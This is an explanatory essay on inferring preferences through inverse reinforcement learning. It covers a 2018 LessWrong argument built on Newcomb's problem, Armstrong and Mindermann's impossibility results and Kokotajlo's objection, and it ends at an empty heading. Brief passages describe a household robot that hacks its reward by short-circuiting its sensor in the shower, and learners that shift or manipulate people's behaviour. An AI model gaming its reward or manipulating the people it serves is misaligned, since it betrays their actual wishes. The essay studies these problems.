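# Inferring preferences from agents whose decision theory is unknown: a 2018 argument from Newcomb's problem and Stuart Armstrong's work

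## What is the 2018 argument, and who made it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what an agent wants from its behavior. In May 2018, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, described a case where this goes badly wrong. A person faces Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which people who leave $1,000 on the table tend to get $1,000,000. She leaves the $1,000 because she wants the $1,000,000. The program considers only that she turned down an extra $1,000, so it infers that she does not want money.

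In *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), the user agilecaveman argues that a simple learner assumes everyone follows causal decision theory, one of several rival accounts of rational choice, and so misreads the preferences of anyone who follows a different one.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that chess suits this well because the score is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The right score for scrambling an egg is much less clear. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program instead starts from behaviour and looks for a reward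 function that would explain it.

For example, suppose a woman drives to work along the coast every morning although the motorway is five minutes quicker. If she picks the route she likes best, something about the coast road, perhaps the view, must be worth at least five minutes to her. We can learn more by applying this method to many travellers. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

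The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Together these determine Q\*(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner has the policy, or a sample of it, and often the transition model, and must find the reward function.

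It cannot do so without some assumption that links reward to policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the problem, made the plainest one: the behaviour is optimal, so the agent always takes an action with the highest Q\*. Real drivers miss turnings, and later work often allows for that. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms now assume either optimality or one of two noisy versions of it. Boltzmann rationality gives every action some chance, and better actions a better chance:

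P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

The number β sets how reliable the agent is. If the coast road is worth two points more than the motorway and β is 1, the driver takes it about 88 per cent of the time. That share approaches 100 per cent as β grows and 50 per cent as β shrinks towards zero. The other noisy model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness, which steers the agent away from plans that one mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would add more time than the faster route saves.

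Even with perfect data and a correct assumption, the answer is rarely unique. Ng and Russell had already pointed out that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. How much a wrong answer matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL to imitate an agent, where a false reward that reproduces the behaviour may be good enough, from using it to find out what the agent wants. A program that wrongly inferred that the woman in Newcomb's problem dislikes money could still copy her behaviour, but it would be unfit to manage her savings.

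### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In agilecaveman's version there are two boxes. Box B always holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if and only if a near-perfect predictor named Omega predicted that the agent would take box A alone; otherwise it is empty. Omega has already made the prediction and filled the boxes accordingly. The agent can now take only box A, which is one-boxing, or take both, which is two-boxing. (Other authors often swap the two labels.)

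| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box A only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two respectable ways of reasoning about this table give opposite advice. One begins from the predictor's record. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The expected sums, conditional on each choice, are then:

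- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The opposing argument, which philosophers call a dominance argument, starts from the fact that the money is either already in box A or not. Let p be the probability that box A is full, whatever the agent now does. One-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so it looks better no matter what Omega did.

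Newcomb's problem does not require near-perfect prediction. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher conditional expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, stress that problems of this type arise wherever others can even partly predict what an agent will do. Their example is an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who can tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate.

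### Three theories of choice

Decision theorists have built a general theory around each of these lines of reasoning, and a third meant to keep the strengths of both. In all three, the agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in which probabilities she should use to calculate it, that is, in what she should imagine when she considers acting differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, the agent picks the action a with the highest E(V | Act = a), where V is the value of the outcome and the expectation uses ordinary conditional probability. Learning that she had left box B behind would be excellent news, because it would mean that box A is almost certainly full, so standard EDT recommends taking only box A. Some refined versions, in which the agent takes account of what she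 expects to choose, recommend taking both boxes.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, which is the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a)). The "do" marks an intervention that sets the action to a, updates everything causally downstream of it, and holds everything else fixed. The contents of box A are not causally downstream of the choice, so they are the same whether the agent imagines taking one box or two, and CDT recommends taking both.

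These two theories usually agree. A student who revises for an exam both raises her chance of passing and gives herself evidence that she will pass. The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something good but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls this the difference between "auspiciousness" and "efficacy", and credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with drawing the distinction clearly in 1978.

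In functional decision theory (FDT), which is much newer, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Formally, she intervenes on the mathematical function she computes instead of on her physical act, so she maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)), where P is her beliefs and G is her map of what depends on what. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7,336 when adding 6,288 to 1,048. An accurate predictor has, in effect, already run the agent's reasoning. Box A is therefore 99 per cent likely to be full if that reasoning ends in one-boxing, and 99 per cent likely to be empty if it ends in two-boxing. The expected sums are again $990,000 and $11,000, so FDT recommends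 one box.

EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons, and they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. There, an imaginary arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because taking it up would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both allow it. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what the agent decides. A single act of one-boxing is therefore compatible with at least two of the three theories, even if the observer knows that the agent wants money.

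Decision theorists still disagree about which theory is right. Defenders of one-boxing note that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent facing two sealed boxes would still have done better by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds to the choice an agent makes, not the method behind it, so anyone who predictably one-boxes can collect the million. They also concede that nobody yet has a general method for discovering, from observation and experiment, which things depend on a decision procedure in the way their theory, FDT, requires.

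The argument about IRL does not depend on the outcome of this debate. It requires only that some people take one box because they want money, and many people say they would. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 31.2 per cent favoured one box and 39.0 per cent favoured two. A learner that observes both groups has to explain why people who may care about money equally make opposite choices.

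### The post and its date

agilecaveman puts two such people side by side. "Agent1" follows FDT and takes one box; "agent2" follows CDT and takes both. A naive learner gets agent2 right and concludes that agent1 values a lack of money. The rest of the post considers six possible replies, among them that the learner might estimate the agent's decision theory along with the reward, and finds none of them an easy way out. It closes with the thought that an agent who knew about the learner might start to behave differently on that account.

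The topic index *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the post's author as agilecaveman and its date as 8 May 2018, with two comments. Stuart Armstrong did not write the post, but it is easy to associate with him because he had been publishing on a closely related question on the same forum for months.

That work began to appear on 13 October 2017, when Armstrong posted *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*; a second copy followed on 24 October. He argued that an agent's behaviour does not determine what it wants unless one first assumes something about how rational the agent is. In December 2017 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann developed the idea in a preprint, at first titled "Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy". The LessWrong post about Newcomb's problem came out five months later.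 Armstrong and Mindermann then published their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The AI Alignment Forum later republished *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in a series on value learning. In a note there, the editor asks whether a machine could learn people's biases and their rewards at the same time, and summarises the answer in both that post and the paper as "Not without more assumptions."

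Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether any learner could separate an agent's preferences from her way of planning when it knows neither. agilecaveman asks what a learner that already assumes one way of planning, the wrong one, will conclude about a particular person. The body of the post does not mention Armstrong, but the comments connect it to his work. One commenter asks whether enough real decisions resemble Newcomb's problem for the argument to matter. In the only other comment, someone replies that the difficulty does not depend on such puzzles, since any bad model of how people choose will produce bad inferences about what they want, and recommends further reading, starting with the Armstrong–Mindermann preprint under its original title.

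## Why would a learner misread a choice in Newcomb's problem?

The very simple learner in *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* is given the actions available to the agent and the one she took. It keeps every reward function that ranks her action at least as high as the others. Applying that rule also requires the outcome each action would have had for her. agilecaveman argues in words, but the steps are easy to write as inequalities.

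### Two actions, then three

Let u(x) be the value the agent places on leaving with x dollars. Suppose agent1 takes only box A and finds the million. A learner that holds the content of box A fixed calculates that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. She took one, so every reward function it keeps must satisfy:

u($1,000,000) ≥ u($1,001,000)

The inequality is false if she wants more money, say u(x) = x, so the learner rules out her true preferences. It holds if she wants less money, say u(x) = −x, so the learner keeps the exact opposite of her preferences as a candidate, which agilecaveman calls "very extremely bad".

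The learner does no better if it accounts for her being unable to see into box A. By the dominance argument, two-boxing is worth more to anyone who wants money, however likely the box is to be full, so the true reward still fails to explain her choice. Philosophers normally take the preferences as given. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that participants care only about the money and value it in proportion to the amount, and then asks which choice is rational. The learner instead has to infer those preferences from the choice.

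So far, "wants less money" has merely not been ruled out. Neither has a constant reward, which means not caring about money at all. The post concludes that agent1 "values the lack of money", but to reach that conclusion the learner needs a way to choose among the remaining rewards, and the post does not supply one. A Boltzmann learner, which models people as making mistakes, has one built in. Suppose an extra $1,000 is worth +1 to someone who likes money and −1 to someone who dislikes it, and β is 1. The first person would leave box B behind about 27 per cent of the time and the second about 73 per cent. If the learner starts with even odds, then after ten one-box choices the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for "dislikes money", and further one-box choices raise the odds of this wrong answer.

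The post then adds a third action, doing nothing, which pays $0. Since agent1 took box A instead, the learner has a second condition:

u($1,000,000) ≥ u($0)

"Wants less money" fails this test, so the exact reversal is ruled out. "Wants more money" is still ruled out because it fails the first test. Rewards that pass both tests include a constant reward and one that rises up to $1,000,000 and then stays flat, which is nearly right. A reward that peaks at $1,000,000 and falls on either side also passes. It could do real damage, because a program managing her savings on that basis would build them up to $1,000,000 and then give away the interest.

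The third action helps a Boltzmann learner more. Someone who dislikes money would almost never take a million dollars when she could take nothing. If the learner considers only "likes money" and "dislikes money", it now correctly picks the first and treats the $1,000 left behind as a small mistake. It is wrong again if it also considers the reward that peaks at a million dollars, because that reward fits the agent's choice better.

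agilecaveman grants that the result depends on the list of actions and on what the learner's states record. If they record which boxes she took as well as how much she won, the learner might conclude that she has something against box B.

### Where the decision theory comes in

According to the post, "a naïve IRL learner assumes CDT as the agent's decision theory". This assumption comes in through the transition model, when the learner works out what agent1 would have won by taking both boxes. The learner could work this out in another way, and the rule for keeping reward functions does not itself involve causes.

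In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's decision theory influences both her act and the prediction, but the act does not influence the prediction. One-boxers therefore tend to find box A full, although taking one box does not fill it. The payoff of two-boxing can therefore mean the average winnings of people who took both boxes, as in EDT, or the average winnings if an outside intervention made everyone take both, as in CDT. The learner in the post uses the second average, but a learner with a record of people's choices and winnings could easily use the first.

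Suppose such a learner has watched many people face a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Its records show one-boxers leaving with $979,000 more on average. When agent1 takes one box, the learner sees her choose the action that pays more and infers that she wants money. When agent2 takes both, it sees a costly choice and infers a wish for less money. With two actions, the four cases are:

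| What the learner assumes | It sees someone take one box | It sees someone take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: the content of box A stays fixed | Wants less money | Wants more money |
| EDT or FDT: the content goes with the choice | Wants more money | Wants less money |

Both agents want more money, so each learner reads one of them correctly and infers the opposite preference for the other. Adding the option of doing nothing also matters in the bottom row. If the predictor is perfect, the learner there must infer that a two-boxer likes $1,000 at least as much as both $0 and $1,000,000, so it may conclude that she wants exactly $1,000.

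The post's claim therefore does not hold for all naive learners. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent who repeats whatever has worked well in similar problems ends up following EDT. A learner that takes its transition model from past payoffs uses the same averages. It is as naive as the learner in the post but makes the opposite mistake.

Showing the learner how much each person won would not be enough for it to interpret their choices. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to earn a high score from an overseer. The agent's decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees the payoff, but the overseer's theory does if the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate the payoff. An IRL program given the payoff still couldn't interpret the choice,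 because it would also need to know what the rejected action would have paid, which nobody observes.

Researchers already knew that mistakes about the effects of actions can cause errors in IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warns that a wrong transition model can make the inferred reward wrong. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard algorithm that assumed users understood the effects of their actions could not recover the rewards of users who misunderstood them. In those cases, somebody is wrong about the world. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the learner can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor and still disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine the other choice.

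### Outcomes that depend on the policy

In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study cases where the outcome also depends on the agent's policy. In their example, if a self-driving car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving from day to day, other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving looks worthwhile. Once everyone knows that a type of car always drives carefully, people start cutting it off.

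Their model, a Newcomblike decision process, has the usual states, actions and discount factor, but the transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, s′, π) also take the policy π as an input. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action she will draw from it. If she takes one box with probability q, one-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 10q + 5, so two-boxing earns 5 more under any given policy. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5q on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

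This affects where a learner should get its payoff records. Someone who nearly always takes one box will usually find box A full when she occasionally tries both, so her experiments make two-boxing look better. Bell and colleagues prove that a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each action, can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. If it keeps exploring, the only such policy in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. By the same reasoning, an IRL program that learned its transition model from one person's rare departures from habit would end up in the top row of the table, while one that compared habitual one-boxers with habitual two-boxers would end up in the bottom row.

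Ordinary Markov decision processes can still handle the usual form of the puzzle. As Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote, most versions have a predictor that forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and an agent who cannot randomise unpredictably. The model then needs only one state, in which one-boxing has the higher average payoff. An IRL program given that model would read one-boxers correctly. If the programmer instead made the content of box A part of the state, two-boxing would pay $1,000 more in either state, and the program would misread one-boxers. The choice of states may seem a technical detail, but it can commit the program to a decision theory.

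The learner also needs to know how accurate the predictor is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that compares whole policies. The transparent box held $1 and the other box could hold $10. One-boxing was best only when the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55 per cent. Below that, even a learner in the bottom row would have to treat one-boxing as a costly choice.

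A learner that assumes CDT won't necessarily misread the choice either. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the person's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is conscious, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into box A. CDT then recommends taking one box, so a learner that assumed CDT and accepted this account would read agent1 correctly. Neal thinks CDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is good but not nearly perfect, and the post's argument still holds in those cases.

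### A version with real money

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a guaranteed $1 plus a second box holding $3 or nothing. Some participants heard that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, while others heard that a random device had filled it. In the first study, 41 per cent of the AI group gave up the dollar, compared with 26 per cent of the random group. In a larger second study, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent respectively.

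Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so both groups should care about money equally on average. A learner that assumed CDT would still conclude that mentioning an AI makes people want money less. Participants rarely explained their choices by saying they liked one option better. Those who took one box tended to talk about the prediction, and those who took both tended to describe their choice as independent of it.

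Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the AI shifted people towards evidential reasoning. The comments fit that interpretation, but the numbers fit it less well. With these payoffs, EDT recommends giving up the dollar only if the predictor is right at least two-thirds of the time, but the AI groups in the second study put its accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. One-boxers and two-boxers held similar views about its accuracy. People more willing to take risks were also more likely to take one box, so preferences may have played some part. Neither CDT nor EDT explains why anyone gave up a dollar when the predictor was a random device. A learner that switched from one row of the table to the other would still misread many of these people.

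### When the agent knows about the learner

The post raises a further complication. If agent1 knows that a learner is watching, and that it will later have something valuable to hand out, she may start taking both boxes so that it sees that she wants money. The post gives no figures. Suppose the learner assumes CDT and will later give a benefit worth V dollars to anyone it thinks wants money. With a perfect predictor, agent1's options are:

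- One box: $1,000,000
- Two boxes: $1,000 + V

Two-boxing pays once V exceeds $999,000. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, V needs to exceed only $979,000.

agilecaveman presents this as something an FDT agent would do, but FDT isn't necessary. An EDT agent would do the same sums and switch at the same point. The benefit is an ordinary effect of the choice, so CDT counts it too. A CDT agent already takes both boxes, so the learner in this example gives her no reason to change. But suppose the learner belongs in the bottom row of the table and rewards people who take one box. By leaving box B, a CDT agent loses $1,000 and gains V, so she switches as soon as V exceeds $1,000. Strictly speaking, neither case is Newcomb's problem any longer, since Neal's conditions rule out any concern with what happens after the episode.

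Once V passes $999,000, everyone who wants money takes both boxes, and the learner that assumes CDT correctly infers that they want it. The inference is correct only because people have changed their behaviour to suit the learner, and each has given up a likely million dollars from the predictor.

agilecaveman worries that a powerful learner of this kind could make people less cooperative with each other. The post does not spell out why, but the prisoner's dilemma suggests a reason. There, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Some philosophers see cooperating with someone who reasons as you do as a form of one-boxing. A learner that assumed CDT could mistake it for indifference to one's own gain, which would give people who want its help a reason to defect. Neal doubts that the two problems are so closely related. Even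 if they are, a learner in the bottom row would push people towards cooperation, so the danger comes from the particular assumption the learner makes.

People adjust their behaviour for algorithms that learn from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people use a music player. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of the participants said that they behave strategically on the platforms they normally use, and some ignore things they like so that they don't get too much of the same. In the theoretical model of *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), strategic users likewise avoid clicking on comedies they enjoy. None of this requires an unusual decision theory, since Cen and colleagues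 define a strategic user as one who maximises her total enjoyment over time, given how she thinks the algorithm works.

Whether a learner would set out to influence people is a separate dispute, which came up in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a learner which treats people's preferences as fixed before it acts has nothing to gain by changing what they say. Armstrong replied that a learner which assumes people are perfectly rational can still behave as if it had something to gain. If someone at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, it will conclude that people like being threatened. The learner that rewards two-boxers can influence people without aiming to, because they know how it will interpret their choices and change them accordingly.

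## What did Armstrong and Mindermann show about separating preferences from planning?

The learner in agilecaveman's post went wrong because it assumed that everyone chooses in the same way. Stuart Armstrong had already asked what a learner could find out without that assumption. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* starts with an agent so simple that we can know everything it does.

### An agent with two buttons

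The agent, H, can press button B(0) or button B(1), and an outside observer controls a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) on every turn. When the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and when the observer presses X again, H switches back. After many turns H shuts off. That is its whole program. Armstrong gives three reward functions that would explain it:

- R(0) counts presses of B(0). H wants to press B(0), and X makes it act against its wishes, as "coercive brain surgery" might do to a person.
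- R(1) counts presses of B(1). H wanted to press B(1) all along, and X frees it to do so, as if from a tiresome social obligation.
- R(2) counts presses of B(0) when the observer has pressed X an even number of times, and presses of B(1) when the number is odd. H always does what it wants, and X changes what that is.

All three explanations are consistent with every button press. One commenter objected that the example leaves out biology. If pressing X once made a real creature less fit, and pressing it again restored it, X had probably damaged the creature, which would favour R(0). But this argument works only if we already accept that a damaged creature is acting against its wishes, and we cannot infer that from a record of button presses.

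### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, state the problem in general terms. Let R be a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and let π be the person's policy. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of her skill, ignorance and bias. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if

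p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the agent's policy π perfectly, including what she would do in situations she never meets. The learner can then predict everything she does, but it still has to work out her planner p and reward function R, and watching her for longer would not help.

Theorem 1 of the published paper is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove this, one can take p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

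Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It rules out only those planners that would not produce π under any reward function. A woman who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may love money, hate it or be indifferent to it, because for each of these preferences there is a planner that would make her leave the $1,000 behind.

This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, where the learner at least knows that the agent chooses optimally and can learn more by seeing her in new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Similarly, the learner cannot infer what an agent wants from what she does without assuming something about how her wants affect her actions.

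### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a program nevertheless settles on a reward function and acts on the person's behalf. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy, measured by what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that whatever policy the program follows, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof compares a reward function R with its reverse, −R. Suppose that the program can bring about outcomes worth anything from −1 to 1 according to R, and that its policy achieves a value of v. Its regret is 1 − v if she wants R and 1 + v if she wants −R. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and the largest regret possible is 2. Aiming for v = 0 limits the program's regret to 1, which is the lowest limit it can guarantee. Watching her does not help, because both R and −R remain possible under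 Theorem 1.

The bound has a precedent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which concerns agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the highest possible reading. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann saw little new in their version, since an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown fault in the sensor. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

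That argument matters because a worst-case bound covers explanations that nobody would believe, such as a planner that ignores what a person wants. We might expect a sensible learner to dismiss such explanations.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea precise: the complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest planner–reward pairs are useless ones. They describe three of these "degenerate" pairs, which would explain one-boxing as follows:

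| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and takes one box anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take one box for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates taking one box and always does what she hates most |

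Each pair predicts her choice perfectly, and none of them involves money. A program that accepted the greedy pair would look for more boxes for her to leave behind. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would keep her away from such boxes. If it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything.

According to Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be written as the shortest program for the policy plus a few lines, such as "return 1 if this is what she does, otherwise return 0". If her policy takes a million bits to describe and the extra lines take a hundred, the degenerate pairs are very close to the minimum.

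Proposition 8 concerns any pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy. Suppose the woman in fact wants money and reasons as FDT recommends. In the negated account, she wants to be rid of money but plans in a way that achieves the opposite. A program designed to satisfy her preferences would, on this account, give her savings away. Preferring the simpler account hardly helps to choose between them, because they are about equally complex: an instruction to choose the lowest score is about as short as one to choose the highest.

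Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as negating a number or applying a planner to a reward function are short to write compared with a human policy. Without this assumption, we could design a language in which the correct account of human behaviour has a one-letter name, making it the simplest account. The reviewer complained that the submitted version of Armstrong and Mindermann put no upper limit on the length of these operations, although its guarantee weakened exponentially as they grew. But they take only a few lines in an ordinary language, and a person's policy would surely take vastly more.

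An appendix covers other ways to measure simplicity. Counting running time as well seems to penalise the greedy pair, since its planner has to rerun the whole policy for each action it compares, but a planner can avoid this by detecting this kind of reward function and running the policy just once. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That rules out all three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

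None of this proves that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. That is Conjecture 9, and the argument for it relies on the shortfall in each state between the immediate reward for her action and the highest immediate reward available:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a)

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. For a sensible pair, B varies from state to state, because people make mistakes and give up immediate rewards for later ones. Unless these numbers are easy to calculate from the policy, a sensible pair must contain them as well as the policy, which makes it longer.

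Armstrong later restated this in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* as the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her policy does. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates the point with a bidder who values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30, and is also prone to anchoring, meaning that an irrelevant number influences the bids. An observer could not tell from the bids alone that the response to flavour is a preference and the response to the number is a bias.

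In the 2017 preprint, Armstrong and Mindermann presented the claim as a theorem, but they assumed that B remains complex even for someone who knows the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption that they had not justified, though their reply persuaded the reviewer that it was plausible. The published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

### Does the result cover decision theories?

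The paper and its appendices do not mention Newcomb's problem, CDT or EDT. The closest they come is the Allais paradox, in which people choose between gambles in a way that breaks the rules of expected utility. But a decision theory can be part of a planner, so one-boxing fits both an agent that uses FDT and loves money and an agent that uses CDT and dislikes money. A learner that considered every planner would not be tied to CDT, as the one in agilecaveman's post is, but it would have no grounds for choosing between these explanations or for preferring either to the degenerate pairs.

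An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives a similar example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, we could look for a line of code that estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but we would then be relying on our ordinary assumptions about people.

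Theorem 1 applies to Newcomb's problem because its proof uses no facts about the environment. The planner in the proof returns the same policy however the boxes work. The result therefore also holds in the Newcomblike decision processes of Bell and colleagues, where outcomes depend on the policy. Propositions 7 and 8 also apply, since they concern program length. If people choose at random, the greedy and anti-greedy planners can no longer reproduce their policies, but the indifferent planner still can.

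The regret bound needs a separate argument because Armstrong and Mindermann state it for ordinary decision processes. Their proof relies on the fact that reversing the reward function reverses the value of every policy. This is still true when a predictor responds to the policy, because a given policy leads to the same winnings whether the person likes money or not. The bound therefore still holds, as long as each reward function has a best policy to measure regret against. It can fail if the predictor responds to what people want. Suppose Omega arranged the boxes so that one-boxing was best both for people who love money and for people who hate it. A program that always took one box would then have no regret, while one that took both boxes might have a great deal.

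### Kokotajlo's objection

In a 2019 LessWrong post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor might be enough after all. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they cannot be much simpler than the shortest way of generating it. That shortest way may be to start with what a person really wants and how she really plans. If so, the sensible pair would be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones, however complicated people are.

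Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. We could instead say that the universe began empty and has a single law listing everything that happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These explanations are only slightly more complex than the simplest one, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

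Armstrong answered in the comments below the post that physicists want to predict events, which is like learning a person's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could achieve that goal, but someone who knew a person's entire policy would still have to separate her preferences from her planning. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same distinction between predicting people and finding out what they want in order to satisfy it. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and they need to separate laws from initial conditions to answer that.

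They did not settle the conjecture either. Armstrong argued that the sensible pair must contain extra facts about biases. Kokotajlo thought this begged the question, since there might be a simple way to calculate those facts from the policy. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought it less likely because nobody had found one. Kokotajlo suspected for other reasons that Occam's razor was insufficient, and was mainly disputing whether the paper had shown it.

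The objection is weaker against Proposition 8. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its negation would be at most a few symbols longer, and the difference would depend on the programming language. Kokotajlo replied that the same trick would undermine Occam's razor in every field. But two physical theories that differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one a physicist uses. The choice matters for preferences, because a program that maximises −R instead of R will do the opposite of what the person wants.

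### Normative assumptions

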